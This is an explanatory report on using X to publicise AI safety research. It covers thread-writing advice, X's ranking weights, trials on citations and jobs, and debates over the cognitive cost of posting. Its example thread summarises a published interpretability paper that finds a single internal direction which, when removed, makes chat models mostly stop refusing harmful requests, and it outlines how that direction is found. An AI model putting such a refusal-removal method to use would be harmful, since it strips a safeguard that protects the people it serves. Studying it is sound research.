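# Posting on X (Twitter) to get AI safety research noticed and to meet collaborators

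## Why do AI safety researchers advise posting on X?

X (Twitter until July 2023) is a social network built around short public posts. Machine-learning researchers use it to announce papers, argue about them and keep track of colleagues, as do many people in AI safety, the field concerned with stopping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Researchers often summarise a new paper in a thread, a chain of linked posts, and some established researchers tell newcomers to put real effort into writing one.

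Part of the reason is the number of papers. Authors in this field usually release a paper as a preprint, before peer review, and most use the server arXiv. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, or about 1,345 a day in that last month. These totals cover every subject, including physics and mathematics, but AI has grown faster. According to Avasthi (2026), arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in the two years when total submissions doubled. Since 1 October 2026 arXiv has accepted only two submissions per person per month, a rule that Boboris calls a stopgap and Avasthi opposes.

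Nobody can read 1,345 papers a day, so readers choose based on a paper's lab, its senior author, or whether someone they trust has mentioned it. Many of those mentions are on X.

Safety researchers also need to reach two groups of readers. Some work in universities and industry labs and follow conferences and arXiv. Others do much of their reading on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites where people post and debate safety work. A paper announced where only one group reads can miss the other, and X is one of the few places both groups use.

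### What Neel Nanda recommends

Neel Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how AI models compute their answers. He has mentored about 50 junior researchers, many of them through MATS, a training programme for people entering AI safety. In a 2025 podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he described X as a major channel for sharing machine-learning research, whether or not that is a good thing. He said he spends quite a lot of time on how to word a paper's main point, and tries to get his MATS scholars to do the same.

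That remark is about where people across machine learning talk, and is not a promise that posting will get a safety researcher hired.

In his written advice to newcomers from September 2025, Nanda instead calls public research output "your best credential". He lists blog posts, arXiv papers, workshop papers and conference papers, but not threads. He does say that he posts on X about all of his own interpretability work, but he calls X "a confusing, chaotic place" that is only "okay" for keeping up with both the academic and less academic halves of the field. He also thinks newcomers worry too much about keeping up, since most new papers, including hyped ones, are irrelevant to them. Someone who took this advice literally would finish a piece of research before worrying about how to announce it.

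The idea in the interview that best applies to posting is "luck surface area", Nanda's term for the number of chances a person gives good opportunities to reach them. People increase it by knowing others, getting involved in things, and sometimes saying yes, so that people bring them offers. His examples are writing a blog post every day for a month, making an unedited three-hour video of himself reading a famous paper, which drew about 30,000 views, and deciding to take over the DeepMind team when its lead stepped down. None of these took place on X. A public post plainly adds to luck surface area in Nanda's sense, but applying the idea to X in particular is the reader's inference.

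On how to write a thread, he is specific:

- About 95% of people never read past the first post, so that post has to contain the paper's whole story. (He gave the number in conversation and offered no data for it.)
- It should fit the old limit of 280 characters, because people must click to open a longer post and won't.
- It needs one striking figure that makes sense without much context. Nanda's *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025) applies the same test to a paper's opening diagram, which should catch the eye as the first image of a thread.
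- Readers meet the post in the middle of unrelated material and may not know that its author does machine learning. A sentence on why the problem matters helps, as do familiar keywords. Jargon hurts.
- The link to the paper should not go in the first post, and a screenshot of the title and abstract is too boring for anyone to read.

Nanda says that communicating research can look like hype, but hype has no substance behind it. He wants researchers to state a paper's main limitation prominently, in the abstract if possible. Part of his argument is that avoiding hype serves researchers' own interests. Experienced researchers can usually tell when a paper is hyped but lacks substance, and they think less of its authors. They are often the people who later hire, supervise or collaborate with other researchers. Nanda admits that hype also works to some extent.

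### Other arguments for posting, and their weak points

Jason Wei, a language-model researcher who moved from Google to OpenAI, started posting seriously in 2022. In *Some observations from tracking Twitter*, he says he did so because research is a social activity and a good researcher has to persuade others to engage with ideas. In AI, he says, this happens largely on X, where people discuss papers, hear about jobs and meet collaborators. He also kept a record of how his posts performed, and came to distrust the exercise. Wei was writing about AI research in general, and from inside a famous lab.

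People outside such labs may need the attention more. *The Visibility Game* (2024), an essay by an AI researcher who had worked on language technology for less-studied languages, argues that a well-known lab or senior co-author brings a paper readers automatically, while everyone else has to look for them. It quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who said that those who sneered at his time online all had "the privilege of not having to be loud in order to be heard". The same argument applies to independent safety researchers. But in December 2024 the essay's author added some doubts. Many researchers the author admired did not seek visibility this way, and some had advised posting less. Publishing good work and going to the main conferences now seemed to be enough for the kind of job the author wanted.

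Another argument is that posting has almost no downside and sometimes brings a benefit. Nabeel Qureshi, a technology writer who does not work on AI safety, reports having met more than 100 people through X. In *The Serendipity Machine (Notes on Using Twitter)*, Qureshi compares each post to a "free option". In finance, an option is a right to a gain without a duty to bear a loss, and the holder normally pays for it. In Qureshi's view, most posts disappear, but occasionally one brings a friend or an invitation. *Posting more better social media rules of thumb*, a piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues similarly that small accounts risk little and could gain a lot. It thanks Nanda among its commenters but says that the people thanked may not agree with it.

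Qureshi himself warns that X can be "a big time-sink" and that newcomers get almost no response until they have a few hundred followers. Nanda's point about hype adds a risk to reputation. The comparison to a free option holds best for someone who posts occasionally about finished work, and Qureshi's advice favors that approach. He tells people to do interesting things first and treat posts as the "exhaust", and to write for the followers they want, since popular posts tend to attract the wrong ones. Early on, he says, thoughtful replies to larger accounts help more than original posts.

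Drew Dimmery, a social scientist who also publishes in machine learning, writes in *Stop looking for the next Twitter* that for a lot of research, the thread is the first version a broad audience can follow. He considers this a problem and blames academic incentives, which reward papers for being rigorous and hard to read. His own paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, was submitted as an introduction, a great deal of mathematics and some simulations, and he and his co-authors didn't think hard about explaining it until he wrote the thread. He finds X and its rivals excellent for discovering papers but hopeless for discussing them, because short posts strip out context and any post may suddenly reach a hostile crowd. He plans to stop writing threads and instead post a link to a longer, readable introduction and discuss the work in private groups.

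Safety researchers can follow Dimmery's advice more easily than most academics because they already have LessWrong as a place to publish the readable introduction. They would still need a first post on X good enough to make people click.

How much these arguments apply depends on what a person wants. X is unusually good for testing half-formed ideas on people who know the subject, or for getting to know people to ask for career advice in a few years. A newsletter is better for keeping up with new safety papers, because it has better summaries and is much easier to stop reading.

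### From a post to a collaborator

Suppose a newcomer announces their first paper on X. The post reaches some of their followers and perhaps a few strangers. Someone with a larger account, possibly a curator who mainly shares other people's new papers, reposts it to their own followers. One of those followers is working on a related problem, opens the paper, and asks the newcomer a question in a reply or private message. The two have a call, one of them runs an extra experiment, and some months later they have a joint paper.

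Wei and Qureshi both report that people meet this way. The process can fail at any step, and neither says how often it does.

The message is the step that a researcher controls most directly, and Nanda's advice on cold emails applies well to it. He suggests assuming that the recipient is busy and may stop reading at any moment. A question that takes under a minute to answer has a decent chance of a reply. Asking to chat about someone's paper, or about work that builds on it, is a much smaller request than asking for mentorship, and can lead to mentorship later. He also recommends writing to a paper's first author rather than its eminent last author, because the first author is more likely to have time. First authors often write the X thread about their paper, so they are easy to find there.

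Authors can also start the conversation. In his advice on Slack and Discord groups for interpretability, Nanda tells newcomers to share work for feedback and then message the people who seem interested. The same approach ought to work on X, where likes and replies show who was interested, though this is the report's inference, not Nanda's.

### How X ranks posts and treats links

Most of what a user sees on X comes from a ranked feed called "For You". X released its code in January 2026, after a promise by its owner Elon Musk to repeat the exercise every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In the description that accompanies the code, X explains that the feed draws on two pools: posts from accounts the user follows, and posts that a machine-learning system retrieves from everyone else. A model then estimates, for each post, how likely this user is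 to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The post's score is a weighted sum of those probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{a} w_a \, P(a)$$

Here $P(a)$ is the predicted probability of action $a$, and $w_a$ is the number of points that X attaches to it. On 13 August 2026 X published the working weights too. The user Peter Mick goes through every release with the help of the AI model Claude, and Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, gave these values in early December:

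| Predicted action | Points |
|---|---|
| Copies the post's link | 20 |
| Replies, where author and reader follow each other | 20 |
| Sends the post to a friend by private message | 5 |
| Follows the author | 4 |
| Likes the post | 0.708 |
| Clicks | 0.274 |
| Bookmarks the post | 0 |
| Marks it "not interested" | −55.72 |
| Reports it | −234 |

Suppose the model gives a reader a 5% chance of liking a post, a 0.5% chance of copying its link and a 0.2% chance of marking it "not interested". Leaving out all other actions, the score is 0.035 + 0.100 − 0.111, or about 0.024. Halving the chance of "not interested" would more than triple the score. A post full of unexplained jargon risks being marked "not interested" when it is shown to people outside the subfield, so the way posts are scored supports Nanda's advice on plain wording, though he did not mention this reason.

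Mick also found that the feed shows strangers only original posts, never replies or reposts. Every post in a thread after the first is technically a reply, so if Mick is right, the feed will show strangers only the thread's opening post. According to Mick, new posts from accounts with under 50,000 followers get a trial among strangers who read the same language, lasting for the first two hours or 200 views, and posts drop out of the feed after 48 hours. In *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, Hutchinson (2026) reported in July that X had begun to boost posts between people who follow each other.

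The exact numbers are not worth memorising, since reported figures differ. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reported in August that copying a link counted as much as 40 likes. By Mick's December figures, it counts as much as about 28.

Sources disagree on whether X holds back posts with outside links. *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026), a piece for musicians, lists "link penalties" among the features of the August code that affect promotion. Mick's December summary has no general link penalty, but it describes a 70% cut for posts by strangers that attract far more link clicks than usual, which X has built and left switched off. Nanda's rule against a link in the first post holds either way, because the space is better spent on the result, although an interested stranger then has to open the thread to find the paper.

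### A model thread

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which Nanda co-authored with Arditi and colleagues, is a good test. It studies what happens inside a chat model when the model refuses a harmful request. The wording below is an illustration, not the thread that Arditi and colleagues posted.

1. **Claim and figure.** "New paper: How do chat models decide to refuse harmful requests? In all 13 open models we tested, refusal depends on one direction in the model's internal activity. Remove it and the model mostly stops refusing. Add it and the model refuses harmless requests too." The image is a bar chart of how often each model refuses, with and without the direction.
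2. **Method.** "We ran each model on harmful and harmless requests, averaged its internal activity over each set and subtracted one average from the other. That gives many candidate directions. We kept the one that controlled refusal best."
3. **Evidence.** "Does the direction cause refusal or only accompany it? Removing it lets harmful requests through; adding it blocks harmless ones. Most ability scores barely change, though scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, fall."
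4. **Limitation.** "We don't know whether this holds for proprietary models or for models above 72 billion parameters. We also don't know what the direction stands for, and our method for choosing it relies on rules of thumb."
5. **Link.** The paper, the code, the co-authors' names, and a longer write-up on LessWrong for people who would rather not open a PDF.

The first post fits into 280 characters and includes the most important limit on the claim, "13 open models we tested". Nanda expects nearly everyone to stop reading there, and those who do will still have a correct impression. The fourth post is the most likely to attract a collaborator, because it gives someone with access to a larger model a specific reason to write. Ending with a plea for replies or reposts would not help, since by Mick's reading X now labels posts that solicit replies and probably removes the points those replies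 would have earned.

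## Does posting bring readers, citations or jobs?

A post by a well-followed account can bring a paper extra readers for a day or two. The evidence that posting leads to citations is much weaker, and the best evidence on jobs comes from one experiment with economists. Nearly all of this research is about people posting other people's papers rather than their own.

### Papers that curators shared

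In *Position*, Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied two accounts that share machine learning papers, run by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki. They found no other accounts that regularly shared other people's new preprints with a large audience. They ran a matched comparison without random assignment, pairing papers that either curator shared between December 2018 and October 2023 with similar papers that neither had shared.

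Weissburg and colleagues tried to pair each shared paper with one from the same venue and year that had a similar number of authors of similar standing. They measured standing by citations and the h-index, the largest number *h* for which a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. To match topics, they used a model that turns a title and abstract into a list of numbers, and paired papers whose numbers were close. They found matches for 6,890 of the papers AK shared and 955 of those Komatsuzaki shared.

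Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for the papers they were matched with. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12. Weissburg and colleagues write in their abstract that the medians were "2-3 times higher", which is right for Komatsuzaki (2.6 times) but too high for AK (1.7 times), who accounts for most of the shared papers.

The curators may be good at spotting papers that people were going to cite anyway, though they can't simply have picked papers that were already popular, since they shared half of them within 24 hours of release and 95% within a week. The matching only partly deals with this. It leaves out the authors' employer, for example, and a famous lab attracts both curators and citations. Some of the topic matches are also loose. One pair compares a paper on how much training data language models memorise with one on data augmentation, which means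 training on altered copies of the same examples. The memorisation paper might well have drawn more citations whoever shared it.

Weissburg and colleagues tried to correct for hidden differences by using peer-review scores. A curator's post shouldn't change a paper's review score, but the paper's quality affects both its score and its citations. So if shared papers also get better reviews, that gap gives a rough measure of how much better they were to begin with, and it can be subtracted:

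$$\text{effect} = \big(E[Y \mid \text{shared}] - E[Y \mid \text{not shared}]\big) - \big(E[N \mid \text{shared}] - E[N \mid \text{not shared}]\big)$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if a paper's citations are above some cutoff and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is defined the same way for its review score. Before the correction, shared papers were more likely to be in the top half for citations by 19 percentage points, the top quarter by 16 and the top tenth by 9. The correction made these effects smaller, but all remained positive and statistically significant.

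This correction helps less than it seems to. Review scores were available for only 939 of 7,222 pairs, and the correction makes the doubtful assumption that hidden qualities affect reviews and citations equally. A striking demo or a fashionable topic can impress a curator and hundreds of later authors without impressing three reviewers. The correction could also go too far and remove part of a real effect, because a reviewer who has seen AK's post might score the paper more generously.

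Even if the whole difference were causal, it would be the effect of being shared by one of two very large accounts. Many researchers whose papers weren't shared presumably posted threads too. A curator's repost is therefore probably worth having, but this doesn't show that writing a thread will raise a newcomer's citations by 70%.

Likes on X are a poor guide to later citations. *GitScholar* (2026) compares the two using 70,000 posts about 52,000 papers, after filtering out bots that post arXiv links indiscriminately. Papers with more likes had slightly fewer citations later. The correlation changed a lot when the comparison included only papers with at least one like, but it remained weak. Stars on GitHub, where many researchers publish their code, predicted citations better. Bots that the filter missed may explain some of this, as may influential academics who aren't popular on X.

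Across science, papers that get more attention on X tend to be cited more. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) reports a positive correlation in 17.6 million observations, which persists when authors' posts about their own work are excluded. Self-promotion is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the remaining posts may not have caused any citations, since people both post about and cite papers that interest them.

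### Randomised trials in other fields

In a randomised trial, chance decides which papers get a post, so curators can't favour papers that would have done well anyway. The trials below come from medicine and the life sciences.

*If I tweet will you cite?* (Tonia, Van Oyen and colleagues, 2016) randomised 130 articles from the *International Journal of Public Health*. The journal promoted half of them on its blog, Facebook and X, in three rounds over about 12 weeks. After 3 to 27 months, the promoted articles had no more downloads than the others and about the same number of citations. Some articles were too new to have many citations, so *If I tweet will you cite later?* (Tonia, Van Oyen and colleagues, 2020) checked again after at least two years. Promoted articles averaged 4.11 citations and the rest 3.65, a difference well within chance. Downloads were almost identical, at 428 and 423.

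The journal had only 403 followers on X when the trial began, so perhaps hardly anyone saw the posts. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) addressed this by posting from their own accounts. The 11 life scientists had an average of about 15,000 followers at the start, and each picked a journal. Every month a random draw selected five of its new articles. The scientist posted about one in their usual style, with a picture and a link, and did not post about the other four. Ten rounds gave 110 posted articles and 440 controls.

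The posts brought readers. In the five journals with daily data, posted articles had 3.9 times as many downloads as controls on the day of the post and 2.6 times as many the next day. After that, the gap was small and erratic. Three years later, posted articles had 12% more citations on Google Scholar and 7% more on Web of Science, a more selective database, but neither difference was statistically significant.

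The trial by Branch and colleagues was too small to support their conclusion that the scientific literature seems resilient to "attention gaming". They estimate that detecting a true 12% gain in citations would have taken about 330 posted articles, and a 7% gain about 770. They can say only that a post from a fairly large account didn't double citations.

The trial with the most encouraging result, *Does Tweeting Improve Citations?* (Luc, Archer and colleagues, 2021), is also the most disputed. It randomised 112 articles on heart and chest surgery. A surgeons' network promoted half of them on Twitter, and its members reposted to a combined audience of about 53,000 followers. After one year, the promoted articles had gained an average of 3.1 citations, compared with 0.7 for the others.

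Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, rebuilt the dataset from a published list of the articles. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *tweeting study yields no benefit* (2020), he reported that after a median of 2.4 years the two groups had 5.5 and 4.9 citations, a gap that chance could easily produce. He also found 16 editorials and 3 reviews in a dataset meant to contain only original research.

Luc and two co-authors replied that they had measured citations at a different time, and that their data were their intellectual property. Davis answered in *Tweeting-Citations Authors Speak, Finally* (2020) that citations accumulate, so such a large early lead should still have been visible. The other articles could have caught up, but his reconstruction shows no lead in the first year either. Without the original data, nobody outside the team can explain the difference, so the trial is not safe to rely on.

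In a newer study, posted articles got fewer citations, not more, though again the difference could be chance. Schmidt, Theiler and colleagues (2025), in *Does social media promotion influence citation counts?*, followed 177 neurosurgery articles for four and a half years after a journal account had given half of them one post each.

| Trial | Articles posted / not posted | Follow-up | Mean citations, posted / not posted |
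|---|---|---|---|
| Tonia and colleagues | 65 / 65 | at least 2 years | 4.1 / 3.7 |
| Luc and colleagues | 56 / 56 | 1 year | gained 3.1 / 0.7 (disputed) |
| Branch and colleagues | 110 / 440 | 3 years | 13.4 / 12.0 |
| Schmidt and colleagues | 89 / 88 | 4.5 years | 12.8 / 16.5 |

Branch and colleagues describe two more trials. In one, 694 cardiology articles were split at random, and the promoted half received 12% more citations. But the promoted articles were also free to read for 24 hours, and the result is not statistically significant in an analysis that accounts for how unevenly citations are spread. The other trial gave 24 headache papers a full publicity campaign, with press releases, custom graphics, news coverage and posts on several platforms. Those papers received 11% to 19% more citations, depending on the database. A single post probably has a smaller effect than a full campaign.

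### Why machine learning might be different

AK's 70% may be so much higher than these trials' 10% or so partly because the matched comparison exaggerates the effect, for the reasons above. Posts on X may also do more for papers in machine learning than in marine biology or surgery.

The second explanation has some merit. In Times Higher Education's *Social media posts about research ‘fail to boost citations’*, Melissa Márquez, one of Branch's co-authors, suggests that scientists mostly use social media to distribute information and don't rely on it to discover new findings in their own areas. Many machine-learning researchers do use X to discover new findings in their field. They also release preprints that anyone can read immediately, and they write follow-up papers quickly, so a new reader can cite a paper within months.

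Who follows an account matters as well as how many people do. The largest account in Branch's trial had about 39,000 followers at the start and posted about articles from *Marine Policy*, bringing an average of 2.3 clicks per post. Branch had about 10,000 followers, posted about a marine science journal, and averaged 54 clicks per post. Branch and colleagues note that accounts with over 10,000 followers typically have as many followers from the general public as from science. Members of the public generally don't write papers, and AK's followers are probably much more likely to write them.

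A study in economics, where researchers also circulate papers before publication, found a result in between. Önder (2023) looked at research that had a column on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their work for a wider audience. The analysis relied on the timing of each column, which should affect how much attention the research got but be unrelated to its quality. Getting at least one post on X raised citations by an estimated 16% to 25%. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because the estimate would be wrong if timing affected citations in some other way, such as by getting more people to read the column itself.

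A post that reaches the right readers seems more likely to raise a paper's citations by perhaps 10% to 25% than to double them. For a new researcher whose first paper might otherwise get ten citations, that would mean one or two more.

### Jobs

Citations take years, and a newcomer usually needs a job or a place on a programme before then. *Social media promotion improves job market outcomes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on hiring with 519 economists who were looking for jobs in the 2022–2023 season. Each candidate wrote a post about their main paper, and the researchers published the posts from one account with about 2,000 followers. They then asked prominent economists to repost, with a comment, the papers of randomly chosen candidates in their subfields. The 80 prominent economists who took part had a median of 13,450 followers.

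Hiring in academic economics goes from first interviews to "flyouts" (invitations to visit and give a talk) to offers. The table shows the average for candidates without a prominent repost and the estimated gain from being assigned one.

| Outcome | Without repost | Estimated gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views of the post | 899 | 3,970 | 2,940 to 5,000 |
| Interviews | 16.6 | 1.2 | −1.0 to 3.5 |
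| Flyouts | 5.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 to 2.0 |
| Job offers | 3.0 | 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.9 |

The reposts clearly brought more views. The effect on flyouts was barely statistically significant, and the effects on interviews and offers were not. Many employers had already chosen whom to interview by the time the reposts went out, which may be why interviews changed little. Women who got a repost received 0.9 more offers than women who didn't. That difference was statistically significant, but it was one of several subgroup comparisons, so it needs to be replicated.

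The flyout result is uncertain because a fifth of the candidates never reported how their search had gone. When Qiu and colleagues allowed for the possibility that the repost had affected who replied, the range of plausible effects on flyouts included zero. They found no effect on salary or job satisfaction, and 92% of both groups had found work by the final survey, so the main benefit, if it is real, was more choice.

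Who reposted a paper seems to have mattered more than how many people saw the repost. Candidates assigned to highly cited economists got 2.1 more flyouts than those assigned to less-cited ones. A larger following didn't help in the same way, and for permanent-track academic jobs, candidates did better when the economist had fewer followers. Enthusiastic wording made little difference. Rousseau (2026), in *Improving the job market in economics (and beyond…)*, suggests that employers can learn from a repost whose research a candidate's work resembles, which is hard to work out from hundreds of application packets.

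In the experiment, candidates from the top 30 institutions gained more from a repost than the others did. This gives some reason to doubt Rousseau's expectation that candidates from outside the top departments might benefit most if everyone could get such reposts.

After an early version of the paper came out in 2024, critics objected that the experiment had harmed the candidates without reposts, because a job that goes to one candidate can't go to another. Qiu and colleagues replied that many economics jobs go unfilled each year, so better information can lead to more hires overall. That defence would be weaker for a programme with a fixed number of places and far more applicants, where a repost can help one applicant get a place only if another loses it.

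### Collaborators and AI safety

None of this research looked at AI safety separately, and citations are an odd measure for a newcomer who wants to find one good collaborator. The nearest thing to a documented case of finding collaborators on X comes from the life scientists. Branch and colleagues came up with their trial during a discussion on X in 2018, and they say their time there also led to other papers and collaborations that would not have happened otherwise. This is an anecdote from 11 people who had already spent years on X and were unusually good at it.

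Wei's and Qureshi's reports of people meeting through X are also anecdotes, and neither is about safety. Such anecdotes overrepresent successes, because people who meet a co-author through a post are more likely to talk about it than people who post for a year and meet nobody.

The trials allow a rough guess at how many readers a post brings. Posts in Branch's trial averaged 2,973 views and 18 clicks through to the article, or about 6 clicks per 1,000 views. Candidates' posts in the economics experiment averaged 899 views without a prominent repost, which would bring about five readers at the same click rate. With the repost, they would bring closer to 30. The figures for a safety paper could be quite different, since the field is smaller, the ranked feed has changed, and Nanda advises leaving the link out of the first post.

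Five readers can be enough if one of them is working on the same problem, which is more likely in a field as small as AI safety, but a newcomer could also reach five such readers by email. Based on the economics experiment, it seems worth asking a mentor or a respected researcher in the same subfield to repost the paper, even if they have few followers. The experiment also fits Nanda's view that the research itself is the credential, because every candidate in it already had a finished paper for employers to read.

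A training programme such as MATS could get better evidence with fairly little effort by randomly choosing which of its scholars' papers a senior researcher reposts, then asking all the authors three months later who had contacted them and what came of it. Messages and calls would be a better measure than citations because they arrive within weeks, and if reposts increase them a lot, a few dozen papers might be enough to show it. By Branch's estimate, detecting a 12% gain in citations would take hundreds of papers.

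## What does posting cost in time, attention and clear thinking?

For most people, writing threads probably takes less time than checking replies and scrolling. As an illustration, four threads a year at three hours each take 12 hours, while checking replies and scrolling for 20 minutes a day takes about 120 hours, or three working weeks. Scrolling is also easier to cut. A researcher can write the thread in a separate document, post it, answer replies at two set times over the next day or so, and keep the app off their phone.

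Time limits don't deal with the thinking that people do about X when they aren't using it.

### Jason Wei's spreadsheet

Between 20 February 2022 and 7 May 2023, Wei logged 83 posts. He included only posts he had put some thought into and left out spontaneous replies. For each post, he recorded the likes and the number of followers he gained in the next 24 hours. Over the whole period, he went from 378 followers to about 23,600.

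About 12,500 of the new followers arrived within a day of a logged post. Wei's ten best posts brought in 8,100 of them, an average of 810 each, while the other 73 brought in about 60 each. Wei also predicted how well each post would do, but his forecasts correlated only slightly with the results.

His two most successful posts announced that he was joining OpenAI and that he had become a research scientist at Google. Neither was about a research finding. He compared six posts by how many followers they brought for each like:

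| Subject of the post | New followers | Likes | Followers per like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining OpenAI | 3,500 | 3,300 | 1.06 |
| Becoming a research scientist | 1,300 | 1,700 | 0.76 |
| New year's resolution for 2023 | 412 | 631 | 0.65 |
| Chinese proverbs in AI | 289 | 2,200 | 0.13 |
| Joke about Mountain View | 64 | 904 | 0.07 |
| Meme about prompting | 85 | 1,200 | 0.07 |

A newcomer with no job at OpenAI to announce can't copy the posts in the top two rows, and the bottom two, which they could copy, brought plenty of likes but almost no followers. Likes are a misleading way to judge these posts, because the meme about prompting got about twice as many likes as the sincere new year's resolution but gained about a fifth as many followers. Follower counts are also only a rough measure of what a safety researcher wants, which might be to meet three people who work on the same problem.

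Wei's record is somewhat encouraging for people who would rather post rarely. As he grew from 378 to 6,900 followers, 41% of the new ones came when he hadn't recently posted. Between 16,100 and 23,500 followers, that share was 61%. Some of them may have come because of his new job or older posts that were still circulating, so the figures don't show that an account grows by itself. When he had four times as many followers, he got less than four times as many likes per post.

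He stopped tracking his posts because keeping score had added "another 'optimization term'" to his brain, and he caught himself filling free moments with ideas for jokes and clever posts that would get a lot of likes. He thought he had fallen for a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Chasing likes might be fine, he says, if the most thoughtful and informative posts got the most likes, but he doesn't think they do. He also decided to look less at likes and new followers and to try to write insightful posts.

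That hurts a researcher's work even if it adds no screen time, because many people work through research problems in those free moments. Wei's remedy is easy to adopt from the start. Anyone who still wants to measure their success could count messages from people doing related work, which are closer to the purpose of posting and much harder to get with a meme.

### The dispute on LessWrong

On 8 June 2024, the LessWrong user Bird Concept published *Two easy things that maybe Just Work to improve AI discourse*. The post suggested that readers open an X account and answer bad arguments about AI with good ones. It also suggested that they join Community Notes, where X users write and rate corrections to posts.

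Showell, in *All of Nate Showell's Comments + Replies*, advised people not to use X at all. He argues that X trains its users to seek social approval in a fast loop, and that regular readers' thoughts start to resemble the posts, which he describes as "short, vague, lacking in context, status-driven, reactive, and conflict-theoretic" (treating disagreements as fights between opposing sides). He thinks alignment researchers should be the last people to take this risk, because they depend on thinking well, perhaps more than anyone else at the moment.

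Bird Concept replied that few LessWrong readers are alignment researchers, and that many of the others are already on X or have spare time with no better use, so this was a small way for them to help. Showell answered that he was objecting to X's effect on people's thinking, not to the time it takes. If X damages how people think, he argued, it damages everyone who uses it, and he thought that giving up clear thinking for influence on X was very unlikely to be worth it for anyone.

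Other commenters disagreed about how far the damage can be avoided:

- Thomas Kwa didn't expect to be affected much if he started using X.
- Ben Pace said that avoiding it was right for him personally, and that he had blocked it for more than half of the previous two years. When he did look up people he respected, he often found them arguing against positions they had no interest in, with people who seemed to have chosen their side for political reasons.
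- mako yass thought people would be fine as long as X wasn't the centre of their social lives. They could write long posts, repost old material and stay reasonable while their opponents were nasty.
- The user "the gears to ascension" agreed with Showell but made a partial exception for people in policy, who may need to be there.

In the reply most relevant to announcing papers, ryan_b asked about people who think and write offline and use X only to share the result. Showell said this was "not as bad", because it lacks the rapid back-and-forth of rewards. His argument is therefore mostly about reading, replying and checking for approval, and applies only weakly to a researcher who posts a finished thread a few times a year and then leaves.

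Showell gave no data for his claim about thinking, and did not reply when a commenter called trevor asked for a source. Wei's account fits the part about approval, since he was rewarded with likes and his mind drifted towards getting more. But Wei also kept a spreadsheet, which most people don't, and he doesn't say that his research got worse.

Showell also makes a more testable claim in *Nate Showell's Shortform*. He is about 65% confident that X makes its users' predictions worse on average, by making them overreact to weak evidence and move too far from base rates. He says he profited on the prediction market Manifold by betting against excitement on X, including over LK-99, a supposed room-temperature superconductor. One commenter called the claim almost certainly true for hyped topics and less likely for others, and suspected that all mass communication has the same effect.

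The profits are weak evidence against X in particular. Showell says elsewhere in the same collection that Manifold's probabilities for sensational events are systematically too high, possibly in part because markets start at 50%. If so, betting "no" on such events would make money whether or not anyone had read about them on X.

### What experiments have found

The best experiment on X's ranked feed supports a narrower version of Showell's worry, that the feed can change what people believe. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to the ranked feed or to a chronological one, which showed the newest posts from followed accounts first. The experiment ran for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed it.

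The median post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the chronological feed. Entertainment accounts supplied 52% of the posts in the ranked feed and 42% in the chronological feed, while news organisations supplied 11% and 27%. Many good threads on safety papers will never get 933 likes, so a researcher who relies on the ranked feed could easily miss them.

People who were switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards more conservative views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. They also used X somewhat more. Their party allegiance and hostility towards the other party didn't change, and the effect on their well-being was small and not statistically significant.

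These findings concern the political opinions of ordinary American users, and X has since changed how it ranks posts. Gauthier and colleagues did not test whether people reasoned less carefully, concentrated for shorter periods or did worse work, and a small shift in someone's political opinions doesn't imply that they have become worse at research.

Other studies have the same gap. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking people's feeds, four of them designed to reduce polarisation. Of ten outcomes chosen in advance, only polarisation, positive experiences on the platform and active time changed significantly. Mental health and political knowledge did not. Political knowledge is the closest either experiment came to measuring thinking, and it is very different from the ability to design a good experiment.

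Better evidence supports the claim that ranking by engagement favours conflict. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reviews earlier audits of X, which found that its algorithm amplified political posts, posts from sources with low credibility, and divisive material that users said they didn't want. In controlled experiments outside X, *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found that personalised rankings which reward engagement increased both polarisation and the consumption of extreme content. These findings make Ben Pace's description of the arguments on X quite believable. It isn't known whether reading those arguments makes a researcher worse at research, and personal experience is about the only evidence.

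### Changing the feed

The obvious remedy is to read X's "Following" feed, which shows only posts from accounts the user follows, instead of the ranked "For You" feed. In an audit, *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found that only 20% of the posts in "For You" came from followed accounts. By the time of the audit, "Following" was no longer strictly chronological, though it still favoured recent posts.

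Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one changes what people see, but it may not save them much time. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched engaged only slightly less, and the difference could have been chance. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modelled a similar change and estimated an average drop of 1.5 reposts per user, although engagement rose in a third of the simulations. In the model, attention also spread more evenly across the accounts that people already followed, which would suit a researcher who wants to hear from lesser-known colleagues as well as famous ones.

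Switching to the chronological feed also doesn't undo what the ranked feed has already done. When Gauthier and colleagues moved people to the ranked feed, those people started following more conservative activists, whose accounts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. In a separate group who already used the ranked feed before the experiment, switching to the chronological feed had no significant effect on political views. A researcher who has used "For You" for years therefore has reason to review the accounts they follow as well as change feeds.

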